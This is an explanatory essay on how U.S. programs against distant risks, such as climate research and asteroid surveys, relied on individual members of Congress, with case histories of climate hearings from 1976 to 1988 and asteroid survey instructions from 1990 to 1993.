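# How long-horizon risk programs depend on individual legislative champions

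## What a legislative champion does for a program

A long-horizon risk program is public work against a harm that is rare or decades away, such as an asteroid impact, a warming climate or the theft of a nuclear weapon. Voters see little benefit from it within an electoral term. In the United States, several such programs owed much of their start to a few members of Congress. George Brown pressed for asteroid surveys, Al Gore held early hearings on climate change, and Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar found money to secure the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Members like these, who put sustained personal effort into one program beyond voting for it, are legislative champions.

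How much a champion can do for a program depends a good deal on whether the champion is a committee's chair, its ranking member, or neither. Both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives (two-year terms) and the Senate (six-year terms), do most of their detailed work in committees. The chair is the majority party's leader on a committee and controls its agenda and most of its staff. The ranking member is the minority party's leader.

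### Why distant risks have few advocates

A legislator who wins money for an asteroid survey has less to show voters before the next election than one who wins a bridge for the district, because the survey produces, at best, a list of objects that will not hit Earth.

Disaster spending offers the nearest thing to a measurement of this problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending in 3,141 American counties with the presidential vote there between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, not for preparedness spending, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Healy and Malhotra note several possible reasons, including that relief mostly reaches people as direct payments while preparedness is a public good,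 that nobody can observe the damage that was prevented, and that the benefit may arrive years after the incumbent has left office. All of these reasons apply more strongly to a harm that may not come for a century.

Other researchers dispute that voters are indifferent. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) used large national surveys and found that most Americans preferred prevention to relief, even when prevention meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and favoured hypothetical candidates who had pursued it. Ballot measures on prevention passed as often as others. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief.

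Both sets of results can be true, because survey respondents learn from the question what a candidate did about prevention, while voters in a real election mostly never hear of it. Either way, the effect on how a member of Congress spends the week is similar, because prevention work earns little credit or the member expects it to earn little.

Protection from an asteroid covers every district equally, so no state's delegation has a special reason to fight for it. A local laboratory or contractor may give one or two members a stake in the contract, but that contract can continue even if its purpose changes so much that the original program is lost. Members who champion the program therefore do so mostly out of personal conviction or because they happen to sit on the committee that handles the subject.

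### The tools, from hearing to oversight

A program often first comes before Congress at a hearing, where a committee questions witnesses in public. A hearing doesn't change the law or provide funding, but it puts the risk on the record and obliges an agency to appear and respond. It is also the tool that most clearly depends on a committee chair. Berry and Fowler explain in *The power of committee chairs* that chairs hire, fire and direct most committee staff, and schedule or block both hearings and markups, the sessions at which a committee amends a bill. An ordinary member can ask for a hearing and, if on the relevant committee, question the witnesses. Committee staff do much of the remaining work, including choosing who testifies.

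Report language is open to far more people. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees, which write the spending bills, accompany each bill with a report that contains instructions to agencies. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) guide, explains that any member may submit a request, usually in late winter or early spring, soon after the president's budget arrives. The subcommittee that drafts the bill then accepts, rewrites or drops the request, and sometimes moves wording that a member wanted in the law into the report instead. Report language is not law, but Congress expects agencies to comply with it. Members cannot directly amend the report on the floor, and Congress generally expects agencies to follow an uncontested instruction even if the final statement on the bill doesn't mention it. A member who holds no chairmanship and no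 seat on the committee can therefore get an agency to study a neglected risk with one paragraph. That paragraph accompanies only one year's bill, however, so a continuing effort may need someone to ask again.

An authorization is more durable. It is a law that creates a program or sets its duties and spending limits, but does not supply the money. Any member can introduce such a bill, but moving it through committee is harder. Berry and Fowler used a score of how far the bills members sponsor advance through Congress, and followed the same members over time. The score stays fairly flat until a member becomes a chair, then rises sharply and remains high while the member holds the post. An ordinary committee seat makes little difference.

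The best-known way around a reluctant chair is to put the program into a larger bill that Congress is sure to pass. Chuzi's *Defense Lawmaking*, a 2020 study of the yearly defence authorization act, describes a small cybersecurity scholarship program that began as a separate Senate bill and became law as part of the defence act for 2018. Committee staff matter a great deal here because they draft the text and know which larger bill has room for it.

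After a program is authorized, it still needs an appropriation, the law that supplies the money and that Congress usually passes each year. The authorizing committees had allowed the same scholarship program up to $10 million in the defence act. Appropriators, who had to fit it into the whole budget, provided $5 million, a figure that appeared in the explanatory statement rather than in the statute.

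Any member can request a spending level in the same spring round that produces report language. A seat on the Appropriations Committee may add less influence than members seem to believe. In the Congresses of 2007 to 2010, senators on the committee secured about twice as much in earmarks, money directed to particular local projects, as other senators. But Berry and Fowler found that senators about to join the committee were already doing just as well. Subcommittee chairs were the exception, and gained a great deal within their own field. These results concern money for a member's home state, so they bear only indirectly on a national program, but they are still a good reason not to treat a committee seat as proof of influence.

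A champion's last contribution is oversight, which means checking how an agency carries out its duties and spends its money. Any member can write to an agency with questions, but sustained oversight takes staff, and most of them work for the authorizing committees. In 2007, by Chuzi's figures, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had 57 staff, while the appropriations subcommittee that wrote the foreign affairs spending bill had five. The knowledge these staff accumulate also gives committees power. In *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry used interviews with congressional staff and every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008, and concluded that committees can rely on specialized knowledge to shape laws even where the traditional procedures have eroded. Staff often serve several chairs in turn, so some of that knowledge can remain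 after the champion who first hired them leaves.

### Three kinds of dependence

These tools serve different ends, and a program can need its champion for one end and hardly at all for another.

A program depends on a champion for its creation if, without that member, the program or the legal duty behind it would never have existed or would have come many years later. Because creation happens only once, a program that needed its champion only for this can continue without them once the president signs the bill.

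A program may still depend on a champion for yearly funding after it has been created. Every year, a member of Congress, the agency or the White House has to want the appropriation. A champion may be unnecessary if the agency routinely asks for the money, but may be the only one asking if the agency regards the work as an imposition. The extreme case is an unfunded mandate, in which Congress creates a duty for an agency but appropriates no money for it.

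A program's dependence on a champion to defend it is the hardest kind to see, because it doesn't show until someone attacks the program. An attack might be a bill to abolish the program, an amendment to strip its money, or a president's budget that requests nothing for it. The defender does not always need to chair a committee, since a respected member of the minority can also bargain, object, and tell colleagues what the program has done. But the defender has to notice the attack in time and care enough to call in favours to stop it, and a program that has gone years without an attack may no longer have anyone who would do both.

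### How a program loses its champion

Champions go in several ways, and each takes something different with it.

| How the champion goes | What the program loses | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement | The seat, the vote and the member's personal staff | Months of notice, enough to recruit a successor or finish a bill |
| Defeat | The same, with only weeks between the election and the new Congress | Committee staff, if the party keeps its majority |
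| Death | Everything at once, including unwritten understandings with colleagues | Committee staff, and colleagues who want to finish the work |
| Promotion | The seat and the committee post | A friend in the cabinet, the White House or the party leadership |
| Loss of the majority | The chair, the hearing schedule and most committee staff | The member, who can still make requests, offer amendments and object |

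Death in office is a real possibility in an institution with many long-serving members. In July 2026, the Congressional Budget Office marked the unexpected death of Senator Lindsey Graham, who had served as chair and ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee.

A champion's promotion to the executive branch can help or hurt a program. The former champion may be able to put the program into the president's budget, which no senator can do, but now works for a president with other priorities and has no vote in committee. When a champion who chairs a committee loses the majority, the champion's knowledge and conviction remain, but the power to call a hearing passes to the new chair. A program that relied on the former chair for its creation has little more to lose, but one that relied on the chair to hold off opponents may be in serious trouble, especially if the new chair is one of them.

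### Programs with expired authorizations

A program without a legislative champion usually survives, even if its authorization expires and nobody renews it.

Congress passes two kinds of authorization. The first creates an agency or program and tells it what to do, and is often permanent. The second, an authorization of appropriations, indicates how much money Congress may provide, commonly for a few years. When the second expires, the first generally stays in force. According to *Federal Budget* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, no general rule in the Constitution or in statute requires a specific authorization of appropriations before Congress provides money. A law that gives an agency a task is normally enough authority for Congress to fund it.

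Both chambers have internal rules against spending without a current authorization. In *Spending on Unauthorized Programs*, CRS specialist Tollestrup (2016) testifies about why these rules stop so little. The House almost always waives its rule for provisions already in a spending bill, and the Senate's rule does not apply to provisions that its Appropriations Committee adds. In practice, both rules still restrict amendments that individual members offer on the floor.

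CBO counts expired authorizations every year. The total in CBO (2020) was 1,046. CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2025), published that July, counts 1,326 that expired before fiscal year 2025 began on 1 October 2024. CBO could match 457 of them to current appropriations, which totaled $500 billion. *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*, from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, gives the same count but dates it to the end of 2025, a year too late. The newest count, in the 2026 edition of CBO's report, is 1,447, with 512 matched to $494 billion in appropriations.

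About half of the lapsed authorizations in CBO's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* had expired at least a decade earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980. CBO warns that its totals involve judgment and show only broad trends. A program may still have funding even if CBO cannot match its authorization to an appropriation, because the wording of the authorizing and appropriation laws may not match.

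CRS (2025) identifies a 2022 act as the most recent authorization for NASA, which runs the asteroid survey. The amounts authorized in that act had expired, but Congress still appropriated money for 2025.

A lapse still has disadvantages. It moves influence from the specialists on the authorizing committees to the appropriators. It also makes life harder for a supporter outside the Appropriations Committee, because the rules still apply to a floor amendment that would add money. And it gives opponents an argument against the program. A House bill by Representative Kat Cammack, the Unauthorized Spending Accountability Act, would phase out the funding of programs that Congress fails to reauthorize within three years. An expired authorization is therefore a poor guide to whether a program has its yearly money and a better guide to how exposed it is to attack. It is an imperfect guide even to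 that, since Tollestrup points out that an authorization may lapse because the committee sees nothing to change, because support has gone, or because members cannot agree on the terms of renewal.

### The difficulty of proof

If a program's budget halves in the three years after its champion retires, the champion's absence may be the cause. But the program may have finished its main task, the danger may have receded, or Congress may have cut every program that year. A member might even give up a committee chair because the program already looked doomed.

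Statisticians have had the same difficulty separating leadership from luck when studying presidents, governors and football coaches. *Leadership or luck* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) measures how much of the variation in an outcome lines up with who was in charge, then repeatedly shuffles the order of the leaders, keeping the length of each one's tenure, and measures again. If the true order fits no better than the shuffled ones, chance and slow trends are enough to explain the pattern. By this test, American governors influence fiscal policy and crime, but there is no evidence that mayors have similar influence. The method can show whether leaders matter as a group, but it cannot estimate any single leader's effect with statistical confidence. It also performs poorly when there are few leaders to shuffle, so it is badly suited to a program with one or two champions in thirty years.

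Some departures are better evidence than others of what a champion did for a program. In an earlier study that Berry and Fowler describe, Jones and Olken looked at national leaders who died unexpectedly in office and compared economic growth in each leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two. Sudden deaths are useful because their timing is unrelated to how the economy, or in this case a congressional program, was doing. A lost majority is far weaker evidence, because the election that takes away the champion's chair may also give it to the program's opponents, and the budget alone can't show whether losing the champion or gaining an opponent did the damage.

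The timing of a champion's departure can also mislead. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so when a member leaves in January, the current appropriation may have nearly nine months left, and the first budget Congress writes without that member may not take effect until the following October. A case history has to allow for this lag. It is more convincing if it can show who wrote specific provisions, who blocked specific cuts, and what happened over the same years to similar programs in the same agency that never had a champion.

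## Climate hearings in Congress, 1976–1988

Historians and participants have documented the early climate hearings in more detail than most small programs, including who called them, who prepared them and what came of them. *Government* (Weart, 2018), an essay by the historian of physics Spencer Weart, follows the agencies and their budgets from the 1950s onward. It is a useful check on *Losing Earth* (Rich, 2018), a livelier account that the journalist Nathaniel Rich wrote for *The New York Times Magazine*. *Losing Earth* tells the story of the 1980s mostly through the lobbyist Rafe Pomerance and the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, and so tends to give them a large share of the credit.

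### George Brown and the National Climate Program Act

Scientists told Congress about carbon dioxide long before any member took up the subject. The oceanographer Roger Revelle testified in the late 1950s that the rising level of the gas might cause severe climate shocks within a century. A National Academy of Sciences panel complained in 1966 that climate had "no single natural advocate in the Federal structure". Climate change received only a few percent of the roughly $50 million a year that agencies spent on meteorology.

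In the early 1970s droughts caused famines abroad and hurt American farmers, and newspapers began to write about the climate. Several groups of scientists drew up plans for a national research program. Staff at the president's Domestic Council then drafted a National Climate Program Act to increase funding for research and monitoring. In May 1976 a congressional committee began hearings that, according to Weart, were the first mainly about climate change. 1619 Education, a website for teachers, lists a hearing in April 1980 as the first on the greenhouse effect specifically. George Brown, a California Democrat who would later press for asteroid surveys, led the 1976 effort. By 1977 his witnesses had included the climate scientists Bert Bolin, Reid Bryson and Stephen Schneider.

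The bill took more than two years to pass. Members introduced six climate bills in 1977 and six more in 1978, and Congress passed the act late that year. Every version threatened research that an existing agency already ran, and Congress was looking for things to cut. The distance of the danger was also an obstacle. When a scientist briefing an official about a 1979 report mentioned that problems might develop in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine."

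The act set up a National Climate Program Office and made the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) the lead agency. The office had a weak mandate and a budget of a few million dollars. Most of the growth in carbon dioxide research happened at the Department of Energy, which spent $1.5 million on it in 1977 and asked for as much as $30 million a year. The department's own officials won those increases, although some of the money was moved from other programs. Brown helped create the office, but people outside Congress did more than he did to find the yearly research funding.

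The increases stopped in 1980, when Congress was trying to balance the budget. Members had already lost interest in climate legislation. They introduced no climate bills in 1979 and at most one a year from then until the late 1980s, even though Brown was in the House throughout. In 1989 Brown called the federal climate research program "a bureaucratic nightmare."

### Gore's hearings and the carbon dioxide budget

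Al Gore, a young Democrat from Tennessee, had heard Revelle lecture at Harvard in the 1960s. After the 1980 election he became chair of an oversight subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology, a post he had lobbied the committee to create. The subcommittee could not write legislation, but it could hold hearings, and Gore told his staff director, Tom Grumbly, that he wanted one every week. Grumbly looked for subjects with a victim and a villain, such as a cancer researcher who had faked his results. According to Rich, Grumbly left the greenhouse effect off the first list because it had neither, and Gore asked him to add it.

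Gore held the hearing with James Scheuer, a New York Democrat, on 31 July 1981. Revelle and Lester Lave, an economist at the Brookings Institution, testified. Older members wandered in and out, and few people remained by the time Lave spoke. The television news that night was about the end of the baseball strike and a national surplus of butter.

By then Ronald Reagan was president, and his administration planned to cut carbon dioxide research, which it considered unnecessary. Staff on the science committee heard that the White House meant to eliminate the Energy Department's program, and they saw that a quick hearing might shame it into backing down. They also had a better witness than in July. In August *The New York Times* had reported on its front page on a forthcoming paper by Hansen and six colleagues, which found that the world was already warming. Pomerance, then at the environmental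 group Friends of the Earth, read the story, went to see Hansen, and asked whether he would testify. Pomerance had been taking the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald around Washington since 1979 to brief officials on the subject, and he knew how rare it was to find a scientist who could explain it plainly.

Hansen testified on 25 March 1982, alongside Melvin Calvin, a chemist with a Nobel Prize for work on the carbon cycle. The science committee's staff had also invited Fred Koomanoff, the new head of the Energy Department program, who was eager to cut budgets. Hansen told the members that the surface had warmed by 0.4°C in a century and that within 10 or 20 years the changes would clearly exceed natural variation. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that Congress had heard enough and should act, while Gore, a Democrat, thought that a majority would never restrict fossil fuels without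 more certainty. Fewer people attended than in July, but this time *CBS Evening News* covered the subject for three minutes.

The Energy Department's program survived largely intact. Weart and Rich both credit Gore with a large part in that, but they differ on the date. Weart writes that hearings and scattered press coverage during 1981 averted the worst of the cuts, while Rich describes a confrontation in March 1982. They may be describing two stages of one fight. Gore also had help from the committee's staff, who learned of the threat, and from several other members, who joined in.

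Hansen was the best witness in the rescue, but his testimony did not restore his own funding. Koomanoff had written in November to refuse the money that his predecessor had promised Hansen, and Hansen had to let go five people, half of his staff. A subcommittee chair who could neither write laws nor appropriate funds could make it embarrassing to abolish a program, but could not restore a particular grant.

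Embarrassment worked because members of Congress learned about science from newspapers rather than journals. They also treated coverage as a sign of what worried their voters; in a phrase that Weart quotes, the press was their "prime detector of the public's fears." A hearing gave reporters a scientist and an official in the same room on a known date, with members who would say quotable things. Weart judges that the 1981 hearings themselves mattered less than the press coverage they generated, which included a *Washington Post* editorial placing global warming in mainstream science. Pomerance had similarly concluded that a study or a speech might get a story, but a hearing was better, provided there was a new finding or a scandal to report.

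Press coverage could also discourage Congress from acting. In October 1983 the National Academy of Sciences published *Changing Climate*, a long assessment with some grim passages. William Nierenberg, who chaired the panel, played them down to reporters and recommended "caution, not panic." The administration's science adviser used the report to dismiss a more urgent one issued the same week by the Environmental Protection Agency, and *The New York Times* ran the story under the headline "Haste on Global Warming Trend Is Opposed." Rich treats this as the moment the issue died for several years. Weart is less gloomy, and describes groups of senators sitting through hours of tutorials on greenhouse gases before everyone's attention moved on.

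Gore continued to hold hearings. In 1984 he called Carl Sagan to testify because Sagan would attract television cameras. Sagan had done respectable work on atmospheres but was far more famous as a popularizer of astronomy. Bad publicity for the White House had saved a program from disappearing, but it did not make research budgets grow. By one pessimistic estimate, the Reagan administration spent less than $50 million a year on research aimed directly at global warming, and the government as a whole spent less on the environmental sciences in the 1980s than it had in the 1970s.

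### Chafee's hearings of June 1986

A different problem, ozone depletion, brought climate back to Congress. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, was thinning badly over Antarctica each spring. Governments were already negotiating over the chemicals responsible, known as CFCs.

In the spring of 1986 Curtis Moore, a Republican staff member on the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, told Pomerance that the greenhouse effect was not a political problem. Political problems had solutions, he said, and no politician wanted to take on something that could only fail. Ozone did have a solution, a treaty, so Moore suggested a hearing on both subjects. Pomerance, who had moved to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, worried that people would confuse the two, but the Republicans controlled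 the Senate and Moore gave him access to the committee. With Moore's help he persuaded John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, to hold hearings on 10 and 11 June.

The World Resources Institute's *Climate Change Is On The Agenda. WRI Helped Put It There* credits Pomerance with helping to organize the hearings and suggesting witnesses. The institute employed Pomerance and so had reason to be generous, but the claim fits what Rich reports. The ozone witnesses were F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who had identified the danger in 1974; Robert Watson of NASA; and Richard Benedick, who led the American side in the treaty talks. Hansen testified on climate with the ecologist George Woodwell and the oceanographer Carl Wunsch. Gore, by then a senator in the minority party, also testified on climate.

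Watson showed a three-minute animation made from satellite data, in which a pink patch over the South Pole grew and darkened to purple through seven successive Octobers. By the second day, which dealt with warming, every seat was taken. *The Washington Post* put the climate testimony on its front page, and other large papers followed. Peter Jennings of ABC News confirmed Pomerance's worry when he warned viewers that the ozone hole could lead to floods and drought.

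Pomerance had suggested that Chafee open with a call for action instead of the usual call for more research. Chafee went further and urged the State Department to start negotiations with the Soviet Union. Moore had the idea of joining the two subjects and Pomerance did much of the persuading, but neither could have put those words on the record from the dais. Gore had worked on the issue longer than Chafee, but he could no longer call his own hearing and appeared as a witness at someone else's.

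### Hansen before the Energy Committee

The Democrats won back the Senate in the 1986 election, and in 1987 three House and Senate committees held a total of eight days of climate hearings. Senator Joe Biden of Delaware introduced a bill to establish a national climate strategy. Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, moved from the House to the Senate in January 1987 and joined the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources.

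The committee's hearing of 9 November 1987 owed more to its chair, Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, than to Wirth. Pomerance and MacDonald had persuaded Johnston that the issue mattered to the future of the oil and gas industry, on which Louisiana depended. A few days before the hearing, the White House budget office, which reviewed government witnesses' testimony, demanded changes to Hansen's. Hansen refused and testified as a private citizen, and the witness list identified him only as an atmospheric scientist from New York. He had prepared an explanation, but no senator asked for one, and the hearing attracted little attention.

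Wirth then asked his legislative assistant, David Harwood, to consult experts, beginning with Pomerance, on a large package of climate legislation. In March 1988 Wirth and 41 other senators, nearly half of them Republicans, asked Reagan to call for a treaty modelled on the ozone agreement. In May Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev pledged to cooperate on global warming.

Hansen had concluded that nobody would pay attention to a hearing on warming in cool weather, and Harwood agreed. Grist (2008) quotes Harwood recalling that the office wanted to "figure out when it'd be really hot in Washington." They settled on 23 June 1988, and by then the country was in a severe drought. Barges were stranded on the Mississippi, crops were failing, and forests were burning across the West. Wirth's office told reporters to expect a major statement from a NASA scientist. Johnston opened the hearing,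 then handed the chair to Wirth, who had moved Hansen to the top of the witness list, ahead of Woodwell, the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, Michael Oppenheimer, Dan Dudek and Bill Moomaw.

Hansen claimed that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that the warming was already large enough to change the odds of a hot summer. Hansen (2021), in *1988*, explains the source of the figure people remembered, 99 percent. The average global temperature normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.13°C. Over the previous two decades it had risen by about 0.4°C, or three standard deviations, and the chance of a random fluctuation that large was less than 1 percent.

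That calculation shows only that the warming was real. The case that greenhouse gases had caused it rested on other evidence. The rate of warming matched what the models predicted, changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions had been too small to explain it, and the stratosphere was cooling while the air below it warmed. Hansen claimed a high degree of confidence about the cause but gave no percentage. The next morning, *The New York Times* conflated the two claims and reported that he was 99 percent certain the buildup of gases was to blame. Hansen still considered that article a fair account of his message and thought most of the others were worse.

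Most news stories about the 1988 hearing, including the television newscasts, wrongly reported that a NASA scientist had blamed the drought on global warming. Hansen and the other witnesses agreed that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. But a summer hot enough to rank in the top third between 1951 and 1980 now had a 40 to 60 percent chance of occurring, up from 33 percent. The wire story that Associated Press (2018) republished for the thirtieth anniversary reported this distinction correctly in its opening sentence.

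Some of Hansen's colleagues were furious. Jerome Namias, a respected weather forecaster, insisted that the drought had no connection with the greenhouse effect. Hansen later conceded that he should not have speculated about why the Midwest and Southeast in particular should get so hot, since his model was too crude to support this. He had also gone well beyond what many in the field would then say. At a NASA meeting that morning, the chief scientist for Earth sciences had remarked that no respectable scientist would claim to have detected a human-made signal.

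### The opened windows

A story about this hearing has become better known than most of the testimony. In 2007 Wirth told the PBS program *Frontline* that "we" had gone into the room the night before and opened all the windows, so that the air conditioning wasn't working when Hansen testified. The blog Fabius Maximus (2010) reproduces the exchange. *Newsweek* printed a similar version four months after the broadcast and may have been repeating it.

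Wirth later retracted the story, telling *The Washington Post* in 2015 that it was untrue, according to *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the online source notes to a book on the climate debate. The notes suggest that he did so for political reasons, because opponents of climate action were by then using the story as proof of manipulation, and they keep the 2007 version for that reason. The retraction may have been political, but that is not evidence that the story was true. Wirth's memory of the occasion was also shaky, since he placed the hearing on 6 or 9 June in the *Frontline* interview. Hansen does not mention windows, and Rich, writing after the retraction, attributes the heat in the room to the weather and two rows of television lights. There is no good reason to repeat the story as fact, since Wirth was its only witness and has withdrawn it.

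The claim that Wirth's office chose the date because it was likely to be hot is much better supported. The 2015 *Post* article also disputed this claim, and attributed the date to the timetable of Wirth's bill. But Stephen Schneider wrote in 1989, a year after the hearing, that Wirth had picked 23 June months earlier because it was the anniversary of the hottest day on record in Washington. Hansen told an interviewer in 2000 that, right after the November hearing, someone had suggested holding one in summer, and Harwood remembered the planning similarly. The bill's timetable may have narrowed the choice, but the people involved were clearly hoping for a hot day.

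### How much the hearings owed to the drought

Hansen's appearances in November 1987 and June 1988 come close to a natural experiment. He spoke to the same committee on the same subject, seven and a half months apart, and hardly anyone noticed the first time. By June he had stronger data and spoke more bluntly, and Wirth and Harwood had prepared the press. Even so, the second hearing seems unlikely to have led the news in a cool, wet summer. Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee, who studied national news coverage of environmental issues, called the timing of the testimony critical and credited Wirth with staging it as an event. Wirth could choose late June, but he could not have known in advance that there would be a drought.

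The revival began before the drought. Members had introduced several climate bills in 1987, four of which mentioned global warming by name, and Weart notes that a tax on carbon emissions was under serious study by early 1988. The senators' letter to Reagan also came before the hot weather. Four days after the hearing, more than 300 scientists and politicians from 46 countries met in Toronto for a conference on the changing atmosphere. The conference called on governments to start cutting emissions and received far more press coverage than earlier warnings of this kind. Climate would have been in the news that summer without Wirth, though it would probably have had less effect on Congress.

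Attention to climate change grew substantially. Grist reports that members had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of 1988, and that 68 percent of Americans surveyed in the months after the testimony had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981. The comparison covers seven years, so the ozone scare and Chafee's hearings must account for some of the increase. None of the bills introduced in 1988 became law. The issue also brought little electoral reward. Gore ran for president in the 1988 primaries partly to draw attention to global warming, and stopped emphasizing it when voters in New Hampshire showed little interest.

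Gore's defence of the Energy Department program is better evidence for what a champion can do, because he had little else in his favour. There was no drought in the news in March 1982, and the hearing room was nearly empty. The outcome depended on a few staff members who noticed the threat and a chair willing to act quickly. Brown's part in the 1978 act is harder to judge, because executive branch staff had drafted the bill, the National Academy was lobbying for something like it, and another member might well have taken it on.

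By 1990 support was fairly broad. In House testimony published in the Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Climate Change, Part I* (2019), Wirth recalled that the largest climate bill in the Senate that year had 12 Democratic and 8 Republican sponsors. Until then, most of the people who kept the subject before Congress were not members of it. Hansen testified in 1982, 1986, 1987 and 1988, each time for a different chair or sponsor, and Pomerance was involved in all four appearances. When Gore lost the power to call hearings, Pomerance went to a Republican who could call them, and when control of the Senate changed parties, he went to a Democrat from an oil state.

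## Asteroid survey mandates, 1990–1998

George Brown took up asteroids about a decade after the climate act. An asteroid more than a kilometre across hits the Earth perhaps once every few hundred thousand years, and could raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Astronomers can predict such an impact decades ahead, but only if they have already found the asteroid, and in 1990 they had found few. The best account of how the subject reached Congress is *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by the astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in many of the events and favoured a bigger search.

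### The aerospace engineers' paper

Scientists had worked out most of the case for an asteroid survey by 1981. That July, NASA held a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, where the geologist Eugene Shoemaker and others estimated how often large impacts occur and discussed how to find and deflect an asteroid. They drafted a 90-page report, but Shoemaker was too overcommitted to finish it, so NASA never released it.

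On 23 March 1989 the asteroid 1989FC passed less than 400,000 miles from the Earth, and nobody noticed until it had gone by. NASA called it a near miss in a press release, saying that six hours' difference would have meant a collision. Chapman points out that this was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit does not quite intersect the Earth's, but the story made headlines around the world. On 26 June David Morrison, a NASA scientist who wrote a book on cosmic catastrophes with Chapman, spoke to about 25 congressional staff at the invitation of the House's Space Caucus. One of them was Terry Dawson, who worked for the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

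In April 1990, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the professional society of aerospace engineers, published a position paper, *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth*. AIAA (2004) names Edward Tagliaferri as the author. The paper cites Morrison's talk to congressional staff the previous June for the estimate that a person's average risk from an impact is comparable to that of an airplane trip. The paper brought this estimate back to Congress with the backing of a professional society.

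At the time, astronomers knew of 96 asteroids whose orbits crossed Earth's, and were finding 10 to 20 more a year. Shoemaker estimated that more than 1,000 others at least half a mile wide were undiscovered. The engineers recommended a systematic and open program to find these objects and chart their orbits, and a study of ways to deflect or destroy one. Additional telescopes would cost only $2–3 million each. For deflection, they suggested adapting technology from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. They hoped the United States and the Soviet Union would lead the effort together.

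### The instruction of September 1990

AIAA lobbied the House science committee, and Brown asked Dawson to draft language for the committee's NASA bill. Dawson's text closely followed the engineers' two recommendations. It called for NASA to hold two workshop studies. The first would cover how to find Earth-crossing asteroids much faster, including the costs, schedule and equipment, and the second would cover how to deflect or destroy them. The committee suggested that NASA finish both within a year and invite other countries to take part.

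This instruction dates from 1990 and was not enacted in the NASA authorization, although Morrison's tribute to Brown, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (1999), dates it to 1991 and says it was. The 1990 index entry in the Congressional Record's *Space Sciences* shows that the committee reported its bill, H.R. 5649, on 26 September 1990, and NASA's *Introduction* to the study that followed gives the same date for the instruction. The phrase "The Committee therefore directs" also points to a committee report, since it would not appear in a statute. The NASA authorization that became law on 16 November 1990 was a Senate bill, S. 2287. Its title, *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), may explain Morrison's date.

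The first federal instruction on asteroids was a few paragraphs of nonbinding report language attached to a House bill that did not itself become law. Brown, a senior member of the committee, and a willing staff member used it to get NASA to study the problem. Brown did not yet chair the committee; Robert Roe of New Jersey did until January 1991.

### Two workshops and a reluctant agency

NASA gave the task to Jurgen Rahe, an official at its headquarters. Rahe appointed Morrison to lead the detection study and John Rather, also of NASA headquarters, to lead the interception study. Morrison's group had 24 members from four continents and held three formal meetings between June and November 1991.

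The proposed Spaceguard Survey took its name from a fictional one in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Most of the dangerous objects come fairly close to the Earth every few years. A telescope about two metres wide can detect them by reflected sunlight as far out as the inner edge of the main asteroid belt, and astronomers can then calculate their positions over the next few centuries. If one were on course to hit the Earth, there would probably be several decades to respond.

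NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* proposed six 2.5-metre telescopes around the world, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. In 25 years they would find 90 percent of the Earth-crossing asteroids larger than a kilometre. At the existing rate, a nearly complete census would have taken several centuries. Comets on long orbits were harder to deal with because there might be no more than two years' warning. Allowing for these comets, the report estimated that the telescope search could deal with about three-quarters of the total hazard.

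NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* records that the workshop met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, on 14–16 January 1992. The meeting went badly. Edward Teller and Lowell Wood, two prominent advocates of the Strategic Defense Initiative, played a large part. Wood and colleagues had written an analysis warning of very small asteroids, which burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Many of the weapons researchers had relied on this analysis and came with plans to shoot at small objects much as they would at missiles. The organizers kept reporters out, which made reporters more curious, and the press began to ask whether weapons designers were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Chapman asked the organizers not to list him as a co-author of the report.

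Politicians who discussed asteroid impacts already risked ridicule. Pete Worden, then on the staff of the National Space Council, had arranged for Vice President Dan Quayle to give a speech to the AIAA expressing concern about impacts. Columnists made fun of Quayle, who was reportedly angry with Worden. Brown was partly responsible for the trouble at Los Alamos, because the instruction Dawson drafted had asked for a study of how to destroy asteroids as well as how to find them.

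According to Chapman, NASA wanted little to do with asteroids partly because of the controversy and the jokes. Wesley Huntress, who ran its solar system exploration, also saw the search as a competitor to the basic research he preferred. In spring 1993 NASA sent Congress brief, watered-down reports on the two studies, printed very few copies and issued no press release. In 1992 it had invited proposals for a reported $1.5 million in extra search funding, but less than $500,000 was left when it allocated the money in 1993.

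### Brown's case to sceptical colleagues

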